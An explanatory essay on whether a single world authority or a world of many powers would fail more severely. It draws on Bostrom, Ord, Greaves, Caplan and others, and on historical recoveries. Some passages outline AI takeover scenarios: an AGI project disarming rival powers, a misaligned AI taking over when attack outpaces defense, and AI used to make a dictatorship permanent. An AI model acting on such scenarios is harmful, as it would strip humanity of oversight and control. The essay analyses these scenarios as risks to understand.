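# Severity of Failure under a Protective Singleton and in a Decentralized World

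## The claim that a single guardian fails worse than many powers

A singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A decentralized or multipolar world, like today's, has several independent powers and no authority above them. Which would be safer depends partly on how often each would fail and on the severity of the failure, meaning how much humanity would lose. A common view is that a singleton does worse on severity, because a world of many powers tends to suffer partial disasters and recover from them, while a singleton's failure would reach everyone and might last forever.

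### What a singleton is

According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton's decision-making agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach, but many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

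The definition allows many forms. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) adds a stable alliance of leading powers. Even a moral code could qualify. Suppose a code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it, and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread until everyone lives by it. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it is detailed enough to make world society act in a coordinated way towards goals, even though nobody is in charge. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the general requirement that humanity behave roughly like one coherent agent.

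A singleton need not be oppressive, or even noticeable. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that acts only as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", guaranteeing security while the world's inhabitants pursue their own aims. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that every singleton would be as rigid and prone to micromanaging as a large human bureaucracy. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party follows its own interest and they all end up with a result they would rather have avoided.

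A singleton does not necessarily protect anybody. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, notes that one might obliterate civilization on coming to power. A protective singleton, such as a guardian superintelligence or a strong world government, is one whose purpose is to prevent catastrophes. It can fail by letting through a disaster it existed to stop, or by becoming a disaster itself. The debate about severity mostly concerns the second kind of failure.

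Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes today's decentralized world as a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security is at stake. Motives also vary widely, so many actors pursue money or power and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. A world could greatly improve its policing and still be decentralized, because a decentralized world is defined by having no authority at the top. Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the same arrangement with AI systems as the powers. Many AIs of roughly equal strength compete and cooperate for a long period, either as a small oligopoly or as a population so large that economics and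 evolutionary theory describe it better than the game theory of a few rivals.

### What a singleton would prevent

Bostrom's 2005 note lists four problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve.

The most familiar coordination problem is the arms race, which is expensive even without a war and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. In a later paper, Bostrom shows how a singleton would deal with it. Suppose a new weapon gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. Each state then has a strong reason to use it, although every state would be better off if none did. With effective global governance, the solution is simple. The authority forbids the weapon's use, orders all sides to dismantle their weapons and sends inspectors, perhaps keeping an arsenal of its own against cheats. Without such an authority, the Cold War superpowers managed only limited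 disarmament in several decades, even though both accepted that the danger was real.

Bostrom also lists a race to colonize space, which would burn up resources that nobody yet owns. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts this outcome if there is no singleton. Another danger on the list is extreme inequality, in which one state, group or person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Bostrom concedes that the winner might then become a singleton, but he argues that a singleton established beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

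The last item is harmful evolution. Bostrom's 2004 paper considers a future population of uploads, human minds that run as software and can copy themselves. Competitive uploads hand over more and more of their mental work to standardized modules that do it more efficiently, and uploads that refuse fall behind. The result may be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings. In a milder version, consciousness survives, but endless drudgery drives out humor, love, art and play. If a single country taxed the efficient kinds of mind to support the worthwhile ones, rivals without such a policy would eventually outgrow it. A singleton has no rivals, so it could keep up the tax indefinitely. Bostrom does not predict that evolution will take this harmful course, but he argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that it won't.

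Stuart Armstrong makes a similar case about nearer dangers in the LessWrong post *Singleton*. He expects a single world government to improve the odds against most large risks. The threat of nuclear war would fade, pandemics would meet one global strategy, and workable rules for synthetic biology and AI would at least become conceivable. Some commenters doubted this. One objected that wars between states would become violent conflicts between groups inside one state, and that governments already mismanage emergencies as predictable as earthquakes along known faults. A reader replied that many countries manage forests well on their own, while fisheries need international cooperation and are severely overfished. Another commenter answered that a government can divide a forest into plots and hold one logging company responsible for each, which nobody can do with fish. So the contrast may reflect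 the difference between trees and fish more than the lack of a world authority.

A singleton could also arise without anyone choosing it for protection. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) might become a de facto world government. The project's governing board would by default decide which instructions its systems follow. If those systems improved themselves very quickly, the project could gain a large enough lead to disarm other military powers and stop anyone from catching up. The note recommends that a coalition of democratic governments run such a project, so that the others could resist if one member turned authoritarian, and that the arrangement be explicitly temporary. Forethought is unsure how likely the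 scenario is, since that depends on how fast and how concentrated AI progress is.

### The claim about severity

Armstrong's case for a world government has one exception. A stable global tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if it left everyone alive. Anyone evaluating a singleton therefore has to weigh the risks it removes against the risk it creates.

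Bostrom argues that a failed singleton would do more damage than a failed state, because "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." He adds that in a decentralized world, rivals, neighbors and emigrants can limit the damage of a failed state by acting on it from outside. A bad singleton would have no one outside it to do this. It might also be "perpetually stable", in Bostrom's phrase, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to block every internal challenge.

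The worry is much older than the word "singleton". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* cites Immanuel Kant's argument that a world government would descend into global tyranny. It also cites the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who in 1979 described an inescapable tyranny and said that opposition to it might bring on endless civil wars. *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a global state would end people's ability to leave a bad government for a better one and, in the worst case, leave them under a tyranny from which there may be no escape.

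AI has given the argument a new form. Millidge calls the singleton world all or nothing because its builders have one attempt at alignment (giving the AI goals that suit humanity). With many AIs, a defect in the first can teach people how to build the second and third. In Millidge's example, the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, without ever seeing it or its precursors. Trial and error on earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well. Millidge's case combines two arguments, that having a single attempt makes failure more likely and that having a single AI makes the failure worse. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes only the second argument, that if a lone optimizer's alignment is subtly wrong, or if conditions move beyond those of its training, there is no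 redundancy and no distributed check.

Step by step, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Failures in a decentralized world are usually partial. They strike some countries, peoples or systems and spare others.
2. Those failures are usually recoverable, in the sense that civilization has a good chance of regaining what it lost.
3. The failure of a singleton tends to be total, because everyone lives under the same agency.
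4. The failure of a singleton tends to be permanent, because the agency can suppress whatever might replace it (an instance of lock-in, entry into a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave).
5. Some permanent outcomes are as bad as extinction, or worse.
6. Therefore a singleton must be much less likely to fail than a decentralized world before it is the safer choice.

The conclusion follows from multiplying each loss by its probability. If one failure of a singleton does as much harm as twenty ordinary disasters, a singleton that fails half as often as the alternative is still worse, but one that fails a hundredth as often is better. The argument therefore implies how reliable a singleton has to be, and it is compatible with the view that some singleton could be that reliable.

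### Where the premises are open to dispute

Critics dispute each of the six steps, and some of the best material against the argument comes from Bostrom, who also supplied its central idea.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't rule out the belief that decentralized disasters stay partial. It holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its semi-anarchic condition. Bostrom imagines, for example, that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Many cities would be destroyed, and in the worst case society would break down until nobody could assemble a bomb any longer. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. That is far short of extinction, so the hypothesis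 could be true even if most such disasters left survivors who rebuilt. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

For AI, much depends on the balance between attack and defense. Millidge expects a mostly well-aligned population of AIs to restrain a rogue one if defense is at least as strong as attack. If attack has a large advantage, a single misaligned AI could do immense damage and perhaps take over. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* also responds to the opposing view that spreading capability across many agents multiplies the points of failure and makes oversight harder.

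Recovery is no more certain. In the story of the easy bomb, the survivors would remember or rediscover how to make one, and the danger would return as soon as they could again produce glass and electric current. Harmful evolution is an even stronger objection to the second premise, because in a world without conscious beings nobody would want to restore the old one. Millidge reports that most people who write about AI have thought a world of many AIs even worse for alignment than a singleton. Competition might erode the values of AIs that started out with good ones, without any single disaster that would alert people to the problem.

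A singleton's failure might not be total. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the hazard by deliberately maintaining different societies within itself, though that variety might not survive if the singleton turned bad. Others object that a world government might be too weak, and a weak government could collapse without bringing down everyone under it. But the powers that would make a singleton's failure total are largely the ones it would need to be useful. A world government too weak to oppress people is probably too weak to disarm the great powers, and it would then give little protection.

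On permanence, Armstrong's informal reading of history is that dictatorships are not very stable. The Soviet Union and China both became less harsh through internal change after Stalin and Mao died. Armstrong, who is not a social scientist, thinks this needs systematic study. The evidence is also limited because those regimes had foreign rivals and a singleton would have none. Isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan are closer comparisons, but Armstrong knows of no large, recent and isolated democracy, which would be the most useful case.

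The claim that some permanent outcomes are as bad as extinction is strongest for lasting tyranny and much weaker for regimes that are merely flawed. Some people call a world government worthless if it lacks a particular feature, such as complete transparency. Armstrong answers that democracies without that feature probably exist today, and asks whether life in them is so intolerable that one would prefer human extinction. Bostrom likewise thinks people who value national sovereignty could reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

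Even someone who accepts all five premises can disagree about how strict the standard in the conclusion should be. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the American technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton and asks for extremely strong evidence. He argues that the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history, including some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. Yet the regimes behind those catastrophes arose in a world of many powers, so they also belong in the record of decentralized failures, although some fell to foreign armies. They show what concentrated power can do to the people under it, but they are poor evidence that a decentralized world is safe. One reader, Rod Deyo, replied to Naam that diversity is not automatically good, giving the example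 of a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Creating a single guardian could also do harm. Jean-Jacques Rousseau feared in 1756 that the evils committed on the way to a world government would outweigh its benefits. Bostrom agrees that trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with significant power, could be damaging and dangerous, but adds that in some situations trying to prevent one could be too.

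## What makes a catastrophe severe: scale, duration and the chance of recovery

The severity of a catastrophe depends on how many people it harms, how badly, for how long, and how likely civilization is to regain what it lost. A war over the creation of a guardian might kill a large part of humanity within a few years, while a tyranny that the guardian later imposed might kill far fewer people but never end.

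### Scope and intensity

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom describes a risk by its probability, its scope (the size of the population at risk) and its severity (how badly that population would suffer). He called this last variable "intensity" in a 2002 paper, a term that avoids confusion with severity meaning the total loss.

Bostrom classifies risks by scope and intensity. Scope can be personal, local, global, trans-generational (affecting numerous generations) or pan-generational (affecting all or nearly all future generations). Intensity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. An existential risk is at least pan-generational and at least crushing. Bostrom's examples of risks below this threshold include a dark age and an "ephemeral global tyranny".

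Bostrom notes that both scales could be extended. A catastrophe of cosmic scope would destroy the potential of a whole region of the universe to produce intelligent life. A "hellish" level of severity, beyond crushing, would cover conditions much worse than death, but Bostrom gives no examples of it. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) gives long torture followed by death as the example for one person and a "global hellscape" as the example for everyone.

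The grid has a drawback for comparing world orders because its scope axis counts people up to the global level and generations after that, which merges the size of a disaster with its duration. A world war and a bad singleton could both harm everyone alive, and the important difference would be whether the harm ever stopped.

Duration matters so much to Bostrom because so many people could still be born. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Parfit believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, since only the second ends human history. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, the future would hold at least 10^16 lives (ten million billion). On this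 reasoning, severity isn't proportional to the number of deaths, because killing the last survivors also prevents all the lives that could have followed.

### Kinds of existential catastrophe

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it, because civilization collapses for good, collapses and recovers repeatedly, or levels off in its progress. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them.

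A singleton and a decentralized world can both fail through what Bostrom calls flawed realization. He warns that global surveillance strong enough to suppress dangerous knowledge could lead to stagnation or to flawed realization under a repressive regime. The lack of a singleton could also lead to flawed realization, in a form he calls ephemeral. In this case, humanity makes good use of mature technology for a while, then splits into factions that can never reunite, and war or wasteful competition erodes its achievements.

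Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses a simpler scheme based on what survives. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He writes that it can leave a world without humans (extinction), "a world without civilization" (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated collapse with survivors forced by a ruined environment to live as foragers forever, and dystopia with "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

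Ord also classifies dystopias by who wants them, according to an EA Forum entry. Nobody living in an undesired dystopia wants it, only some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. The tyrannical singleton is an enforced dystopia, but the other two kinds can arise without a tyrant. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes some of Ord's examples of desired dystopias, including a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion.

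Whether a protective singleton has failed can depend on how existential catastrophe is defined. Suppose it permanently banned risky research and everyone lived in modest comfort. Bostrom would classify this as permanent stagnation. Ord would probably agree, since the Convergence Analysis post quotes his view that irrevocably giving up further technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* objects that the most popular definitions of existential risk are "techno-utopian", and someone who shares that objection could see the comfortable, static world as a success.

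### How much loss is enough

Ord leaves the threshold vague and allows some remote chance of recovery. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries to define the idea exactly and finds a problem with each obvious definition. Defining existential catastrophe as extinction leaves out permanent tyranny. Defining it as the loss of the best future still possible also fails. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so this definition excludes the takeover, although the concept is clearly meant to cover it.

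Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Let V be the expected value of the future before an event, V_E its expected value if the event happens, and V_X its value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

V − V_E > α (V − V_X),

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. In words, an existential catastrophe is nearly as bad as extinction, or worse.

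The definition still has to specify which probabilities to use. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly uses powerful AI to make its rule permanent, while the public goes on hoping for its fall. If the public one day learned the truth, it would expect a much worse future, but it seems wrong to call the discovery the catastrophe. Greaves's solution is to judge an event by what it would cause rather than by what news of it would reveal. The takeover then counts as the catastrophe even if nobody recognizes it for generations.

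Any threshold also leaves out losses that fall below it. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), new bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilization by 5 per cent at all future times. If an undamaged future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Minimizing existential risk would therefore mean choosing the government, which is the worse option. The 5 per cent loss is permanent but not drastic, and a protective singleton could cause it even while doing its job perfectly.

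### Conditional severity

Conditional severity is the expected loss given that a failure has occurred. Multiplying it by the probability of failure gives the overall expected loss, so a world order that fails often but mildly can have the same overall expected loss as one that fails rarely but severely.

Suppose ten regions face the same decision, such as whether to rely on a new technology, and any such decision has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. If one central authority decides for everyone, there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten regions fail. If each region decides for itself and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). The average loss is one region in both cases. Conditional severity, the average loss when there is a failure, is ten regions under the central choice and about 1.5 (one divided by 0.65) under separate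 choices. The chance that ten separate choices all fail is one in ten billion.

Someone who only counted lost regions would be indifferent between the two arrangements, but someone who agrees with Parfit that losing the last part of humanity is far worse than losing any earlier part would prefer separate choices. The example assumes that a central authority errs as often as a region does, though better advice might make it err less often and political capture might make it err more often.

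Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The regions might buy from one supplier or believe the same mistaken theory. Suppose all ten adopt a single common answer half the time and otherwise choose independently. The average loss is still one region, but the chance of losing all ten rises to 5 per cent. Losing them this way is a common-cause failure, in which one shared defect brings down many parties at once. Even if the regions shared an answer only 1 per cent of the time, total failure would have a probability of one in a thousand, ten million times higher than with full independence.

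Regions may become alike even when each acts prudently. *Systemic risk from investment similarities* describes this problem in finance, where spreading investments lowers the risk of one portfolio but can make different investors' portfolios overlap, so that one shock hurts them all. Ten governments that each follow the best available advice could likewise become vulnerable to the same shock.

Spillover, in which one region's failure damages others, also raises the average loss. If each region that fails through its own choice has a 10 per cent chance of making each of the others fail, the average loss rises from 1 region to about 1.8. The table compares the four versions.

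| Arrangement | Chance of any failure | Average loss given a failure | Average loss overall | Chance of losing five or more regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central choice | 10% | 10 regions | 1 region | 10% |
| Ten independent choices | 65% | 1.5 regions | 1 region | 0.16% |
| Ten choices, a common answer half the time | 38% | 2.7 regions | 1 region | 5.1% |
| Ten separate choices with spillover | 65% | 2.7 regions | 1.8 regions | 8.5% |

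With modest spillover, separate choices are almost as likely as a central one to ruin half the world, and they do more damage on average. Shared answers and spillover have the same conditional severity here, but the average loss is much higher with spillover, so a comparison requires the probability of failure as well as conditional severity.

Stronger spillover might eliminate disasters of moderate severity. *The Downside of Heterogeneity* reports a model of agents who assign tasks, in which one agent's failure can set off others. When the agents differed widely in fitness, either a few of them failed or almost all did, and losses between 50 and 85 per cent almost never occurred. Countries may not behave like simulated agents, but the result is a reason not to assume that disasters in a world of many different countries must be moderate.

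The chance of recovery depends on how many regions fail together. Untouched regions can send food, experts and money to a ruined one, but if too many fail there may be nobody left to help, and a partial loss becomes permanent. In the example with independent choices, if the world could not recover from losing five or more regions, separate choices would lead to an unrecoverable loss 0.16 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for the central choice. If losing three were too many, separate choices would do so 7 per cent of the time. If losing two were too many, the figure would be 26 per cent, and the central choice would be safer.

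Nobody knows where the real threshold lies. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are serious enough to justify strong efforts at prevention, but that it is unclear how plausible it is that they would cause extinction. *No Place to Hide*, a review of regional resilience, finds that no place on Earth is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia does best across the widest range, but it would still depend on continued trade and international cooperation. The survivors of a large disaster may therefore be less able to rebuild than we would expect from their number.

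### A thousand-year tyranny and a ten-thousand-year recovery

Suppose a global tyranny lasts a thousand years, then falls, and humanity recovers completely. With a billion people alive at any time, each living about a century, ten billion people would spend their lives under it, about a millionth of the 10^16 lives in Bostrom's conservative estimate. If humanity had only a million years left, which Ord gives as a typical species' span, the tyranny would take up a thousandth of the future. It would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, although it could easily cause more suffering than any regime in history.

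Nobody living in the first century of the tyranny could know that it would end. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, consider a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as an inescapable one. But if humanity does escape, it is odd to say that its potential was permanently destroyed. Like Greaves, they resolve this with expected value. The takeover is an existential catastrophe because it destroys most of the future's expected value, and an unlikely escape is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises it. Neither term applies if the tyranny was always likely to fall.

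They also describe a regime with no chance of escape that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. In their view, most of the damage happened when the regime took hold, because from then on some disaster was bound to destroy humanity. So a tyranny's severity depends less on how many years it lasts than on the chance, at the start, that people will ever escape it.

Greaves adds a case in which permanence is the wrong test. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in unrelieved torture, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the loss could equal that of extinction. Greaves thinks the case is unrealistic and suggests that a definition might reasonably exclude it by requiring permanence.

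The other hard case is a collapse from which civilization recovers after ten thousand years, about the time since the first farms. The people living through it would hardly think of it as temporary, but an EA Forum entry counts a collapse as existential only if it is global and irreversible, and *The Precipice* explicitly excludes new dark ages. Bostrom goes further and calls a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the whole future, provided that humanity then does well.

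That proviso matters a great deal, because the survivors have to stay alive until the recovery. Bostrom argues that a cycle of collapse and recovery cannot plausibly go on forever. The longer it lasts, the more likely it is to end, either in technological maturity or in permanent collapse and perhaps extinction. A single recovery also becomes riskier the longer it takes. If a small and poor population had a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each thousand years, and recovery took about ten thousand years, the chance of extinction before recovery would be about one in ten.

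## How a world of many powers limits and repairs its disasters

Bostrom lists five ways the outside world limits the damage when one state among many goes wrong: rivals overtake the failing state, foreign powers intervene, inhabitants emigrate, technology arrives from elsewhere, and better-run societies serve as models for reform or revolution. Each depends on conditions that a world of many powers does not always meet.

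### The five correctives

Competition makes a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system poorer and weaker than its neighbors, but this helps its people only if the rulers feel the weakness as a threat. Tokugawa Japan, which kept out almost all foreigners from the 1630s, felt that threat in 1853, when American warships that it could not match arrived to demand access to its ports. The government fell fifteen years later and its successor began to industrialize, so the correction took more than two centuries. Competition has not corrected North Korea. The country fell far behind South Korea decades ago, yet the same family still rules it and now has nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

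Intervention requires a foreign power strong enough to win and willing to accept the losses. The clearest success is the defeat of Nazi Germany. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), argues that only a crushing military defeat could have removed Hitler, who faced no serious opposition at home and whose generals favored a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. By then the Nazis had killed about 25 million civilians, most of them in occupied countries. Intervention protects a regime's neighbors better than its own citizens, because regimes that killed mainly their own citizens had less to fear from abroad. By the estimates Caplan uses, the Soviet regime killed about 20 million civilians and Mao's about 65 million, including 30 million who starved in the Great Leap Forward, and no foreign army ended either regime.

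Emigration requires a way out and somewhere to go. It helps those who leave even if their state never changes, and sometimes so many leave that the state comes to an end. Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, gives the example of Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi that had 10,000 to 15,000 people about a thousand years ago and a priestly ruling class that practiced human sacrifice. People began to move away, the population halved within fifty years, and just over a century later the whole region was empty. Jews trying to escape Nazi Germany had far less success. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss the refugees, and nearly all the countries declined to take in more.

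The strongest case for emigration as a corrective comes from the law professor Ilya Somin, who wrote the Cato Institute essay against world government. Somin calls emigration "foot voting" and thinks it is in some ways better than voting in elections. One voter has almost no chance of changing the result, so most voters have little reason to learn much about policy. People deciding where to live have a strong reason to choose well, because their choice takes effect. Under a world government, people would have no other government to move to, so they could only vote, and they would lose that too if it stopped being democratic.

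But many people cannot leave their countries now. Communist states made foreign travel difficult for almost everyone, and most rich countries restrict entry from poor ones. Somin concedes that a world government might expand foot voting by removing barriers between countries, but notes that many governments tolerate or enforce barriers to movement inside their own territory, and a world government might do the same. States could also agree to admit more migrants without giving up their independence, but their borders are not that open today. For now, emigration limits the harm mainly for people with money, skills or a country willing to admit them.

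Knowledge can return to a stagnant or ruined society if somebody elsewhere has kept it and the society is able to use it. China is a good modern example. *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Florian Jehn's 2024 literature review in Existential Crunch, estimates that moving from a pre-industrial to a rich industrial economy typically takes about 500 years. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 per cent to 25 per cent in 50 years by borrowing knowledge from countries that had already industrialized.

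Roman Britain shows how slowly knowledge can return. Kemp describes a woman born there in 360 who might have grown up in a prosperous market town where people used money and spoke Latin. By sixty, she would have been living in a country without large towns, currency or Roman administrators. The eastern half of the empire kept all of these for another thousand years, but Britain had lost the trade and government that would have brought them back.

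A better-run society can serve as a model if people in the failing one can see it and have the power to copy it. Somin thinks the West's example played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and that the new democracies of Spain and Portugal probably encouraged democratization in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s. The Chinese students who demanded democracy in 1989 also had foreign examples in mind, but the army crushed their movement and the Communist Party still rules. Contact between independent states can also spread disasters. Mao modeled his collective farms on Stalin's, with even deadlier results.

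### How totalitarian states have ended

Unlike an ordinary dictatorship, a totalitarian state tries to remake human behavior by controlling almost every part of life. Caplan asks whether the main totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and fell to foreign armies. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors relaxed the Soviet and Chinese systems.

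Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave laborers. The leaders who removed him silenced public criticism of Stalin's rule but did not resume mass murder. Reliable party veterans became hard to find as they aged, and in 1985 the leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms grew beyond his control. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China changed faster. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had in effect returned farming to private hands and begun to move towards a market economy, though China remained a dictatorship.

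Caplan argues that these systems fell because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He thinks the main reason was probably that freer countries existed alongside their own. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials, who saw the outside world at first hand, lost faith in their own system. He rejects the idea that the systems fell because they did not work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

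A totalitarian state could try to prevent this by closing itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, so that its future leaders know less about the alternatives. But such states have trouble developing new ideas of their own, and without foreign ones they would fall further behind every year, until another country could overthrow them at little risk. Caplan's dilemma is that a totalitarian regime can stay in power only if its future leaders believe in it, but to keep up with its rivals, it must expose them to influences that weaken their belief. A global totalitarian state would escape the dilemma because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

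The correctives depend on variety among the powers as well as on their number. Caplan considers the world of George Orwell's *1984*, where three totalitarian states fight a perpetual war. The dilemma disappears there because the elites see nothing better abroad and each state has to keep pace only with two other stagnant ones. A war among them might also leave a single winner. The rulers would mainly have to fear secession, since each additional country could liberalize and make the rest look bad.

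The evidence for this theory is thin, as Caplan recognizes. There have been few totalitarian states, and the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so interconnected that they are roughly one case. Khrushchev's reforms also fit the theory less well than Gorbachev's. They began soon after Stalin's death, and the men who made them had seldom been abroad and had themselves lived in fear of Stalin. If their main motive was fear of another Stalin, the rulers of a global tyranny might relax it for the same reason, unless technology had removed the problem of succession. North Korea is also hard for the theory to explain, because it has passed power from father to son twice without liberalizing, and its richer neighbors have not overthrown it.

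Ordinary dictatorships face only a weak form of the dilemma. Many provide a reasonable standard of living, so contact with richer countries does little to demoralize their elites. They can therefore safely allow enough contact to keep up with those countries. Caplan notes that authoritarian government has been quite durable and is arguably still the most common kind. Outside pressure has thus been more effective at ending the worst regimes than at ending ordinary dictatorships.

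### Recovery after partial disasters

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and around a tenth of the world's population. According to a video by the channel A Happier World, which summarizes a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Europe's population returned to its earlier level after two centuries, and the plague did little to hold back technology or the economy. Europe recovered in the sense that it regained what it had lost, but six or more generations lived and died before the recovery was complete.

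Recovery from the world wars was faster. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, yet most of the economies it wrecked had passed their prewar output within a decade or so. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed nine buildings in ten, but a nearby bank reopened within days and the city regained its population within ten years. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, however, and the devastated countries of Europe had American aid. The wars also produced the League of Nations, which didn't prevent the second war, and the United Nations. Bostrom calls them the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government.

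Archaeological evidence goes much further back. Jehn reports a 2024 study by Philip Riris and colleagues, who combined radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies to estimate changes in population over the last 30,000 years. Every region in the study had repeated declines. Recovery from most of them took 100 to 500 years, and the longest lasted 2,000 years. Societies that had declined more often recovered faster. Jehn reads this as a warning, since modern civilization has had little practice at recovering.

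Some failures of government are hardly disasters. When Somalia's dictatorship fell in 1991, the country lost its central government. Kemp reports that a decade later deaths of mothers in childbirth had fallen by 30 per cent and infant deaths by 24 per cent, and that most measures of welfare had improved even relative to Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia. School enrolment and adult literacy got worse, mainly because Western donors withdrew their aid for education. This supports the general argument, because Somalia's welfare without a state depended partly on what still reached it from outside.

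If the whole world collapsed, no outside society could help it recover. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez asked whether humanity would survive such a collapse for at least a generation. In the worst of three cases, a war with nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99 per cent of people, destroys much of the infrastructure and cools the climate. About 800,000 people remain. Rodriguez thinks extinction is fairly unlikely even then, because the survivors could live on leftover food while they learned to farm and fish. Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not only when fewer than 80,000 people are left, and perhaps only when fewer than 8,000 are.

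Much of this optimism rests on a calculation about scattered groups. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' chances are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors instead form 8 groups of a million, with the same chance for each group, it is 0.99^8, or 92 per cent. But the chances may not be independent, because a single cause, such as years in which nobody could grow food, could kill every group however many there were.

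Jehn estimates that survivors reduced to hunting and gathering would still need about 5,000 years to return to a modern economy, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, even under favorable conditions. They might never recover, because earlier generations have used up the coal that was easiest to reach. They also could not industrialize in fifty years as China did, because no advanced country would be left to learn from. They could learn only from what their ancestors had stored. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models cycles of collapse and recovery, treats the share of its capacities that a civilization keeps and the delay before it rebuilds as things people can improve in advance. Its examples are libraries of essential knowledge and the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which holds over a million seed samples.

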